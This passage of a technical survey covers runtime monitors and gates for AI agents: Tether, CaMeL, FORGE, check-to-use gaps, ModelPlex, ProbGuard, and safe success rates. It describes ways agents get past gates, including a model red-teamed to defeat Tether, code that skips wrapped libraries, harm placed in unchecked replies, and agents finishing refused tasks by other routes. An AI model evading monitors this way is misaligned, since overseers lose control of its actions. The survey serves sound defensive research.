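In Wu and colleagues' system, a language model judges the observed effects. Tether, which Google DeepMind and others presented in November 2026, applies formal rules to them. It builds on the method behind `try`. However, `try` guards against accidents, and Lamprou and colleagues exclude programs that deliberately resist it from its scope. Tether treats the agent as an adversary, so it needs much more information about what a command does. It handles each command as follows.

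1. A component called Isolate runs the command on a copy-on-write layer.
2. Isolate records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or contacts the network. It can do this for a Python script or a compiled tool as well as for a simple copy command.
3. A local proxy receives all outgoing network traffic and holds each request.
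4. Isolate condenses the system calls, of which there may be thousands, into a short sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, copy and upload.
5. A monitor written in Lean checks each abstract action against the policy and updates its security labels, which record how sensitive each file is.
6. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

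To infer the abstract actions, Isolate keeps a list of the files that each process has read, and passes the list on when one process hands data to another. What the process does next determines the action:

| What the process does | Files it has read | Inferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a file | None | Write |
| Writes to a file | One | Copy from that file |
| Writes to a file | Several | Combine those files |
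| Prints output | One or more | The agent reads each of those files |
| Sends data to a network address | None | Send |
| Sends data to a network address | One or more | Upload each of those files |

Network requests can't always wait until the command has finished, because the command may need the reply to continue. Tether therefore checks the actions up to that point and immediately forwards or drops the request. If the rest of the command then breaks a rule, Tether can still discard the file changes but can't recall the request. Its handling of files is much like the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues, which withhold actions and release them later.

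### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Suppose a company keeps an inventory of its servers in `data/servers.csv`. An agent may read this file for local checks, but the contents must not leave the company. The agent may also upload a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, to an outside site. At the start the inventory has the label Sensitive and the report has the label Public. A simple version of the policy allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent runs three commands:

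| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload the report to the site | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from inventory to report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Upload the report to the site | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, character for character, and so are the abstract actions that Isolate infers from them. Only the label differs. Write $\sigma(f)$ for the label on the contents of file $f$. When a command copies a source $s$ to a destination $d$, the new label is

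$$\sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \mathrm{loc}(d).$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for the more restrictive of two labels, and $\mathrm{loc}(d)$ is the label that the folder containing $d$ gives to its location. Here the folder is Public, so the report's new label is $\text{Sensitive} \sqcup \text{Public} = \text{Sensitive}$.

The old label of $d$ doesn't appear in the formula, because a copy overwrites the old contents. If the agent next copied a public template over the report, the report's label would return to Public and the upload would pass. But when a command adds text to the end of a file, the old contents survive, so Tether combines their label with that of the new text.

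Copying the inventory also leaves the label on the agent's memory unchanged, because the inventory never reached the language model. If the agent had printed the inventory instead, its memory would have been labeled Sensitive. Tether's full policy uses the higher of the memory's label and the file's label, so it would then refuse every upload to an outside site, even of a harmless file. Tether cannot rule out that the agent put something from the inventory into that file.

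### What the proofs cover and what only tests cover

Tether's Lean proofs, including those of the policy's seven invariants, cover arbitrarily long sequences of abstract actions. One invariant keeps secret data on the local network. Another prevents an agent from gaining administrator rights after it has taken in sensitive or untrusted data. Other proofs, about the policy language itself, show for example that adding a permissive rule never cancels another rule's denial and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

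No proof covers the step from system calls to abstract actions. The invariants apply to a real command $c$ only if the data flows that Isolate infers, $A(c)$, include all the flows that actually occur, $F(c)$:

$$F(c) \subseteq A(c).$$

If Isolate missed a flow, a file would keep a label that is too low, and the monitor might allow an upload that it should deny.

The researchers tested this step in two ways. First, a program generated random sequences of file operations with known correct labels. It then wrote shell scripts that performed the same operations in various ways, ran them in Isolate, and compared the resulting labels and verdicts with the correct ones. Second, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed the gaps that testing revealed.

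These tests found real bugs, so they are worth running, but those bugs are also a reason not to treat the last result as proof. Anderson's objection to relying on friendly attackers applies here too. The trusted base is also much larger than the Lean monitor, since it includes Isolate, the Linux kernel, the proxy and the software that records system calls.

### Why soundness costs false alarms

Isolate is designed to infer too many flows rather than too few. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes today's date to `b.txt`, Isolate infers a copy from the first file to the second. System calls show that the script read `a.txt`, but not what it did with the contents in memory. Whether the output depended on `a.txt` is a question of noninterference, which a single trace isn't enough to settle. Assuming that it did is sound but raises some false alarms, while assuming that it didn't is unsound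 and misses some real leaks. The eBPF verifier likewise assumes the worst case when it has lost track of how two numbers are related.

The clearest example is a search command such as `grep -r`, which looks for a word in every file under a given folder. If an agent runs it on the whole disk to find one setting, the command opens every file it can, including secret ones. Isolate infers that the agent has read them all, and Tether blocks it.

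Strictly speaking, the inference is correct. If the search prints no line from a secret file, the agent has learned that the word isn't in that file. But few owners would want to stop an agent for that. Searching only the project's folder would avoid the problem.

False alarms can also build up during a long run. Under the strictest form of tracking, anything that sensitive data may have influenced is labeled sensitive and keeps that label. This is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end result, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels are useless.

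Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents that pass data to one another. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label, since a gate is likely to block such calls. In tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, five agents that communicated through a central coordinator had a share about 5 percentage points higher than agents with direct links. The coordinator picked up every label that passed through it. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered the share. But labels spread even in the best arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't solve the problem. The simulation contained no language models, so it shows how labels spread under fixed rules but not how much useful work real agents would lose.

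A system can slow label creep by tracking influence more precisely. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that giving a model's answer the labels of everything the model has read is sound but may be too cautious. It describes an alternative in which software identifies the messages that influenced the answer, and the model answers again with only those messages. The second answer needs only the labels of those messages.

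The other remedy is declassification, a deliberate decision to lower a label. A person might check a summary of the inventory and declare it public. Tether's developers left this out because their policy didn't need it, though they say it would be easy to add. With declassification, the guarantee depends on whoever lowers the label, because if they lower it by mistake, the monitor lets sensitive data out.

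### Tests on recorded runs

The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmless runs, the agent did only an ordinary programming or administration task, while in the harmful runs it also pursued a harmful goal. The rules were the same for every task, but the labels and the lists of permitted files and addresses varied. The comparison included only runs that Tether could trace completely and whose actions it has a model for.

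For comparison, the researchers used Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
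| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Neither version of Auto Mode detected harm hidden inside scripts, which is the weakness that a trial run is meant to fix. With Tether's policy, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs, but it sometimes allowed requests to addresses that the policy didn't permit. It could also give different verdicts on the same run.

Tether's advantage varied between the benchmarks. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with the policy blocked 82.4% of harmful runs and 14.7% of harmless ones, while Tether blocked 100% and 2.3%. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy blocked 98.6% of harmful runs and 1.7% of harmless ones, while Tether blocked 5.0% of the harmless runs. An owner who minds interruptions more than an occasional missed harmful run might prefer Auto Mode there.

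Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from reading secret or sensitive files, as in the search example. In another 50, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it contacted an address that the task hadn't declared. The researchers think Tether was right to flag these 57, and many owners would probably agree, at least if the monitor prompted them instead of blocking the action.

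The false-alarm rate may be higher on new work because the policy's shared rules were fitted to these benchmarks. A language model drafted the policy, and the researchers tested each draft on benchmark runs, revising it until the invariants held and it no longer blocked too many harmless runs. However, they didn't use the harmful goals to set the labels for individual tasks.

The perfect score also leaves out the runs that Tether can't model. Some involve databases or background processes, which Tether doesn't yet follow data through. It can detect many of these runs and block them or ask the user. In others, whether an action is harmful depends on its meaning. For example, an agent asked to edit a program might make a harmful change that produces the same system calls and labels as a good one. A monitor that relies only on system calls and labels can't tell the two changes apart, so it must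 either allow both or block the work that the user asked for. The researchers put the share of runs that depend on meaning at 28.2% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena. These appear to be shares of the replayable runs outside the main comparison, not of all runs.

Judging such a change requires reading it. The language model in Wu and colleagues' system gets a short report that includes the changed lines of small text files. When the report left out those lines, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. One trial run could therefore give evidence to both a formal monitor and a language model.

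### CaMeL

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts the language in which an agent can write actions instead of observing arbitrary commands. It separates the user's trusted request from untrusted text such as emails and web pages. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

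A privileged model, which reads only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has a second, quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address. The quarantined model reads the email but can't use any tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

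The email can still influence which address the quarantined model extracts, so CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program, tags every value with its source and who may read it. The address comes from an email, so it is untrusted. Before the program sends the reminder, a policy checks the tags and the address. If the address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

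*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't create new ones. This requires the privileged model to plan without reading the data, whereas Tether lets the agent read anything the policy permits and change its plans any number of times.

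CaMeL can track data more precisely than Tether because its interpreter carries out every step of the program itself. If a program reads two files and uses only one of them in an email, the email gets only that file's tags. But this precision ends at each tool call, where CaMeL depends on the information supplied about the tool. If a tool runs shell commands, the tags don't show which files a command has copied. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using CaMeL with a sandbox.

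*Operationalizing CaMeL* also argues that even restricted Python is hard to analyse in advance, partly because the types of values are known only at run time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) instead presents a small language designed for proofs. A computer-checked theorem shows that every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a form of noninterference. The guarantee is probabilistic because language models choose their words partly at random, and it does not cover what an observer could learn from a program that never finishes.

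CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected agents that each used CaMeL, and found that text one agent treated as untrusted could reach the next agent as part of its instructions. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

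## What a check assumes about the world, and how runtime monitors test it

Tether's theorems apply to a real command only if Isolate has inferred every data flow, and CaMeL depends on what its interpreter knows about each tool. Every gate rests on assumptions of this kind. Suppose a gate receives a proposed action $a$ and a set of facts $f$, and someone has proved that it allows the action only if a condition $\varphi(a, f)$ holds. The owner wants more than that. For every action $a'$ that takes effect, $\varphi(a', s_u)$ should hold, where $s_u$ is the real state of the world at that moment. The proof gives the owner this only under four assumptions:

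- Every action that takes effect has passed through the gate (complete mediation).
- The facts $f$ match the real state $s_c$ at the time of the check.
- Nothing that matters to $\varphi$ changes between $s_c$ and $s_u$.
- The executor, the software that carries out the action, does what the gate approved, so $a' = a$.

A proof about the gate's code or policy can't establish any of these assumptions, because they concern the software and the world around the gate.

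### Actions that go around the gate

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a gate that wraps the functions an agent framework uses to start tools. It also wraps two common libraries for web requests, in case a tool contacts the network by itself. Each wrapper holds the call until the gate returns a verdict. Code that opens a network connection without those libraries bypasses the wrappers, and the researchers make no guarantee about it.

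An agent's reply to its user can be a gap of the same kind. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 14.1% of attacks succeeded when the only defence was to repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results. When FORGE also enforced rules about where data came from, 0.9% succeeded. The benchmark counted some of these as successes even though FORGE had blocked the calls. In the rest, which made up 0.2% of attacks, the harm was in the agent's final reply, which no gate checked. Enforcing the rules also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

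A designer can close many such gaps by taking away the agent's means to act without approval. For example, FORGE can add a password or other credential to a web request after approving it. If the agent never holds the credential, the service rejects any request that bypasses the gate. Mediation then depends on the service's login check rather than on whether someone has found and wrapped every library.

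B. (2026), in *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*, proposes a test for whether a gate actually controls what an executor does. The executor must be unable to proceed without approval from outside its trust domain, and unable to approve its own actions or to forge or rewrite an approval. A denial, a timeout, missing evidence or an unresponsive gate must each stop the action. B. uses the term "surrogate boundary" for any arrangement that the executor can bypass. Signed records of every decision don't change this, because the executor may have issued them itself. A wrapper inside the agent's own process does poorly on this test. FORGE, for example, reaches its verdicts in a separate service, but code in the agent's process can act without a verdict by avoiding the wrapped functions.

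B.'s document is version 00 of an Internet-Draft and has no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. B., an independent researcher, submitted this one in May 2026 for information only, and its stated expiry date, 17 November 2026, has passed.

### Facts that are wrong or missing

A gate can receive wrong facts from an outdated database, a faulty tool or a forged log entry. A missing fact can also keep a prohibition from applying, as in the earlier example of a refund whose fraud lookup fails. FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones and treats every fact it can't derive as false. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. If FORGE fails to record that the agent read a sensitive file, that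 rule doesn't block the email.

Like Isolate, FORGE reduces the danger by recording too many dependencies rather than too few. It assumes, for example, that a model's message depends on every message in the conversation the model received.

The agent's own picture of the world is often wrong too. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent for tool calls that took something false for granted. One call, for instance, imported `env` from a module that contained only `Env`. If $\mathrm{Pre}(a)$ is the set of conditions that a call $a$ presupposes, its false beliefs in the workspace state $s$ are

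$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \in \mathrm{Pre}(a) : p \text{ is false in } s \,\}.$$

At least one call with a false belief occurred in 43.9% of the runs (46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones). More than 85% of these calls involved files and folders or Python names and packages. Agents that recovered took a median of three steps. Four-fifths of the sampled runs were failures, so the 43.9% figure is too high for an agent that usually succeeds. But it also undercounts false beliefs, because the researchers searched only calls that had produced an error and so missed any false belief that led to a wrong result without an error message.

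StateMirror checks the conditions a call presupposes against the real workspace before the call runs, in a median of 1.5 milliseconds. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94% of its warnings were right, and judging by its scores, it caught about 72% of the calls based on false beliefs. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through, whereas LeanGuard denies the call. Both choices are reasonable, because a coding agent that tries to open a missing file usually gets an error message and loses a little time, but a shop that pays a refund on unverified facts may not get the money back.

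### A balance that changes after the check

Suppose an account holds 100 dollars and the rule is that no payment may overdraw it. An agent proposes to pay 80.

| Time | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The gate reads the balance and approves the payment of 80 | 100 |
| 10:00:01 | The electricity company collects a direct debit of 50 | 50 |
| 10:00:02 | The bank carries out the approved payment | −30 |

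The gate's check was correct for the state it read, but that state could change before the transfer ran. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. When an agent sends several transfers at once, the gate can count the ones it has approved, but it can't account for a direct debit, which never passes through it.

One remedy is for the bank to lock the account, blocking every other change from the check until the payment. This keeps the balance from changing in between, but it delays the electricity company, and if the gate crashes while it holds the lock, the account may stay frozen. A reservation is less restrictive because it sets aside only the 80 dollars and leaves the other 20 available.

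The bank can also give the account a version number that goes up with every change. The gate reads a balance of 100 at version 17 and issues an approval that names this version. The bank then compares and pays in one indivisible step:

`if version = 17 then pay 80 and set version to 18, else refuse`

The direct debit has already raised the version to 18, so the bank refuses the payment, and the gate has to check again with a balance of 50. An incoming deposit would also raise the version and cause a needless refusal. The instruction "pay 80 if the balance is at least 80" avoids this, but only if the bank can evaluate the condition itself.

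An approval should also work only once. Here the payment raises the version, so nobody can use the approval again. But if the approval depends on a record that the action leaves unchanged, such as proof of the customer's identity, the version stays the same and the agent could repeat the payment. The approval then needs a serial number that the bank accepts once. (LeanGuard's dispatch records serve the same purpose.)

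Some systems offer other ways to make sure a check applies to what is actually used. A program that checks a file by its path and then opens the same path may get a different file, because an attacker can replace it in between. If the program opens the file first and then checks the open file, later changes to the path don't affect which file it uses. FORGE's developers applied a similar idea to a coding agent in the editor VS Code. The agent may send its code to the shared repository only if security scans have run since the latest edits and cover them, so any new edit requires a new scan.

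Human review lengthens the gap between the check and the action. AEGIS lets a person consider a call for up to five minutes, and a balance could change in that time. The gate should read the facts again after the person approves.

### Measurements in AI agents

Few researchers have studied this gap in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, lists only two papers about it.

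In the earlier one, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that require at least two tool calls. They judged by hand whether a later call depends on something an earlier call read, such as an inbox or a calendar, staying the same. In 56 tasks it does. This counts the tasks where a change could cause a problem, not how often problems occur, since in most of them nothing would normally change between the calls.

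In the benchmark's Slack tasks, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong shortened it to 0.07 seconds by fusing the two tools into one. The model can't consider the first result before a fused tool makes the second call, so fusing suits only steps that need no judgment in between. Their monitor for risky sequences, which relied only on tool descriptions, found only 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

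Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that can operate a web browser, on pages that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. They describe the fault as a change in what an action refers to. If $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the button or value that action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$, the fault occurs when

$$\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

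All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600. The price is $500 when the agent reads the page and $700 by the time it clicks. In another test, a subscription offer slides over the link the agent is about to click, and agents that aim at screen coordinates click the offer instead. Agents that identify the link often avoid this mistake, but identifying the "buy" button doesn't help them with the ticket, because it is still the button they meant to click.

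A browser can't freeze a page while a model plans, so a check and a click can't be a single step. Jiang and colleagues instead record changes to the page's structure, text and layout during planning and cancel the click if they find any. This shortens the gap between the check and the click from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The method can't detect a price that has changed on the server but not yet on the page. It could also cancel many clicks unnecessarily on a page that refreshes constantly.

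### When the effect differs from the intention

Even if the gate approves the right action in the right state, the executor may do something different. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes the target $T$, the effect an action should have, from the realized effect $R$. The action succeeds if $R$ matches $T$. In a clean failure, the action has no effect and the agent finds out, so it can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect with $R \neq T$ and nobody gets an error message.

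Althoubi measured silent failures on 640 edits to Python files, with the correct result of each edit fixed in advance. An edit can specify its location by line number or by quoting the code it replaces. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that had to match the quoted code exactly never failed silently, but they often failed cleanly, and only 17.6% succeeded across all the disturbances, which included indentation changes. Approximate matching raised the success rate to 97.7%, but the other 2.3% were silent failures, and for multi-part edits the silent share rose to 39%.

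The wording of an action therefore affects how reliable an approval is. "Replace lines 40 to 52" may refer to different code by the time the edit runs. An edit that quotes the old code fails if that code has changed, just as the payment that names a version of the account fails if the account has changed.

When a verifier can't determine whether an action is valid, it has to abstain or guess. Althoubi tested this with 9,930 shell commands. Checking the syntax and whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Also checking each option against the program's help text caught 95.8%, but it rejected 10.0% of the valid commands because the verifier had failed to extract some real options from the help text. When the verifier abstained on the most ambiguous kind of option and let those commands through, it rejected only 7.0% of the valid commands and still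 caught 95.8% of the invalid ones. However, none of the planted errors involved that kind of option, so the test couldn't measure how many errors abstaining would miss.

Althoubi's remedy for edits is to refuse them when in doubt, for example when the quoted code appears in two places. This left one silent failure in 8,320 trials. Allowing shell options when in doubt is defensible because a program usually reports an error if it doesn't know an option, while a misplaced edit often goes unnoticed until much later.

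Althoubi assumes that the executor is faithful and that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't cheat. Without those assumptions, the approval has to specify the exact action, and someone other than the executor has to check that the action matches the approval. In the payment example, the bank could compare the amount and recipient it receives with those in an approval signed by the gate.

### Writing the assumptions down

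An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component guarantees and what must be true of its surroundings for the guarantee to hold. *Securing AI agents*, by sasylabs, describes FORGE this way. One component records the agent's history and guarantees that the history is accurate. Another decides on actions and guarantees correct verdicts if the history is accurate.

FORGE uses sequence numbers to keep this contract. Every update to the history gets a higher number than the last. Each request for a verdict includes the number of the last update in the history behind the action, and the decider waits until it has processed all updates up to that number. This can fail if a tool starts several tasks at once and they exchange messages that no wrapper records. The numbers also cover only FORGE's own records, so the decider would still not detect a direct debit between the verdict and the payment.

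Palumbo and colleagues' overall guarantee is that an action the policy denies never executes, given complete mediation and faithful observation. In a test, agents looking up drug labels made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. They answered every question correctly in both cases.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) criticizes FORGE for not separating assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the agent. FORGE's contract is between two of its own parts, whereas the paper's system, ContrAgent, uses contracts between the agent and its environment. For example, a contract might guarantee that the agent never sells shares without approval, assuming the approval tool reports only genuine approvals. If an unapproved sale occurs, an investigator can ask whether the tool broke the assumption or the agent broke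 the guarantee.

### A monitor derived from a proof

A monitor can check some assumptions while the system runs. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, note that runtime verification works for more systems than static proof does, but gives up full coverage. The two methods complement each other because a proof can cover every run of a model, and a monitor can check whether the present run is one of them.

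ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives such monitors for machines that software controls, such as cars and trains. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the form of the original proof:

$$A \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,S$$

Here $\alpha$ is one cycle of the model, in which the controller makes a decision and the machine then moves according to the laws of physics. The formula means that if $A$ is true at the start, the safety condition $S$ is true after any number of cycles. To get a monitor, ModelPlex starts from the formula

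$$\langle\alpha\rangle\,(x^+ = x),$$

which means that some run of $\alpha$ leads from the current values to the values $x^+$ that the sensors report next. It turns this formula into plain arithmetic through a series of proof steps, so the monitor comes with a proof that it is correct.

A car moving at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. Suppose engineers assume a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² and prove that the car never hits an obstacle if it starts to brake with at least $v^2/10$ metres left. At 20 m/s, that distance is $400/10 = 40$ metres. On a wet road, where the car decelerates at only 3 m/s², it needs $400/6 \approx 67$ metres. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the car on this road because the braking assumption is false there.

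The arithmetic for the monitor is simple. If the car has braked for $t$ seconds, the model requires $v^+ \leq v - 5t$. Suppose the car starts to brake exactly 40 metres from the obstacle and the monitor checks after half a second:

| After half a second of braking | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 17.5 m/s | 18.5 m/s |
| Highest speed the model allows | 17.5 m/s | 17.5 m/s |
| Distance left | 30.6 m | 30.4 m |
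| Distance still needed to stop | 30.6 m | 57.0 m |

On the wet road, the monitor correctly reports that the car no longer fits the model, but too late to stop it from hitting the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. Engineers can prevent the collision by proving safety for braking at 3 m/s² and always keeping a distance of 67 metres, which is more than dry roads require. Alternatively, they can have the car test its brakes lightly well before it needs them, so that the monitor detects the wet road while there is still room to stop.

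Imprecise sensors make detection harder. If each speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s, the wet-road readings of 20 and 18.5 could also come from a car that slowed from 20.5 to 18, which the model allows. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to systems whose state the monitor can measure only partly or imprecisely.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, adds a fallback. An advanced, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

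The monitor has to switch controllers early enough to allow for its delay. Suppose it checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². In one cycle the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, and it would then need another 40.8 metres to stop on a dry road. The monitor must therefore switch to the braking controller if the distance is less than 42.8 metres.

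Simplex protects against a bad decision by the advanced controller, but the simple controller would also fail on the wet road, because its proof assumes the same brakes. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors can guard an unverified controller as Simplex does, but they also check whether the machine's behaviour fits the whole model.

The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) hands over control in the other direction, from a fixed program to a general agent or a person. It learns the program for a recurring office task. Before each step that changes something, a vision-language model estimates whether the step should run now. If the screen no longer fits the program, the system blocks the step and can hand over the task. A general agent can handle surprises better than the program but is less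 predictable, so the handover doesn't replace a verified fallback.

### Warnings before a violation

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to look further ahead with *ProbGuard*, a system that estimates the chance of a later violation.

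ProbGuard reduces the state to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. It then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

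Suppose the stove is on and the robot is away. At each step it returns with probability 0.7, stays away within the time limit with probability 0.2, and exceeds the limit with probability 0.1. The chance $x$ that this absence ends in a violation satisfies

$$x = 0.1 + 0.2x, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 0.125.$$

The chance of staying safe is 87.5%. ProbGuard intervenes if this chance falls below a threshold $\theta$ that the user sets, so it would intervene at $\theta = 0.9$ but not at 0.7.

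The researchers tested the warnings in a driving simulator, on seven scenarios that ended in a violation and on a separate set of safe drives:

| Rule that the car broke | Warning at $\theta = 0.3$ | At $\theta = 0.5$ | At $\theta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop for a red light, scenario A | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Stop for a red light, scenario B | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
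| Stop for a red light, scenario C | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| No collision, scenario A | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| No collision, scenario B | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe drives** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that threshold. The column without false alarms is more informative. Four of the warnings in that column would give a driver or a planner time to react. The other three came less than a second before the violation, and a car travelling at 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop even on a dry road.

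With the household robot, safety and task completion depended on the response to a warning. Without ProbGuard, 40.6% of tasks involved unsafe behaviour and the robot completed 59.4%. At $\theta = 0.9$, halting the robot after a warning cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the robot completed only 10.4% of its tasks. Adding the warning to the model's prompt and letting the model reconsider cut unsafe behaviour to 14.1%, and the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks.

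ProbGuard's estimates also provide less assurance than a ModelPlex monitor does. The researchers learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculate that it would take between 185 and 1,016 to be 95% confident that the estimated chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. More runs wouldn't help if the chosen facts omit something important. For example, if they don't include whether the road is wet, ProbGuard estimates the same chance of stopping for a car on a wet road as for one on a dry road.

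## What happens after an action is refused

A gate can guarantee that a refused action doesn't take effect, but it doesn't control what the agent does next. The agent may meet the missing requirement and ask again, repeat the same call, look for another way to get the same result, or give up. Halting the household robot after every ProbGuard warning was very safe, but it left about nine in ten tasks unfinished. So the number of bad actions a gate stops is a poor measure of how well the agent's tasks turn out.

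### Safe success rate

The safe success rate is the share of tasks completed both correctly and without a policy violation. For $n$ tasks, let $R_i = 1$ if the agent completes task $i$ correctly and $V_i = 1$ if it breaks a rule at any point along the way, with both 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i).$$

Suppose a shop's agent attempts the same ten refunds with and without a gate:

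| How the task ended | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no violation | 3 | 4 |
| Correct, with a violation | 4 | 1 |
| Not completed, no violation | 2 | 5 |
| Not completed, with a violation | 1 | 0 |

The gate stopped a violation in five tasks. In one, the agent then asked the customer for the missing confirmation and finished properly. In another, it finished by a different route, which broke a rule the gate doesn't check. It gave up on the other three. The plain success rate fell from 70% to 50%, while the safe success rate rose from 30% to 40%.

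If the agent behaves as before until its first refusal, the change follows a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{SSR}_{\text{gate}} = \mathrm{SSR}_{\text{no gate}} + rB - F.$$

Here $B$ is the share of tasks in which the gate stops a real violation, $r$ is the share of those that the agent then completes without a violation, and $F$ is the share of tasks lost to false alarms. For the refunds, $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.4$. Correct refusals can't lower the safe success rate, because a run that was about to break a rule would not have counted as a safe success. But if agents rarely recover, $r$ is close to zero and correct refusals hardly raise the safe success rate.

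### A verifier that saved few tasks

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax* on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran each task three times. In one design, the agent's calls ran immediately. In another, a verifier that knew the company's rules checked each proposed call and sent rejected ones back with a criticism. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed call ran anyway.

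The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, yet almost no tasks ended as safe successes:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
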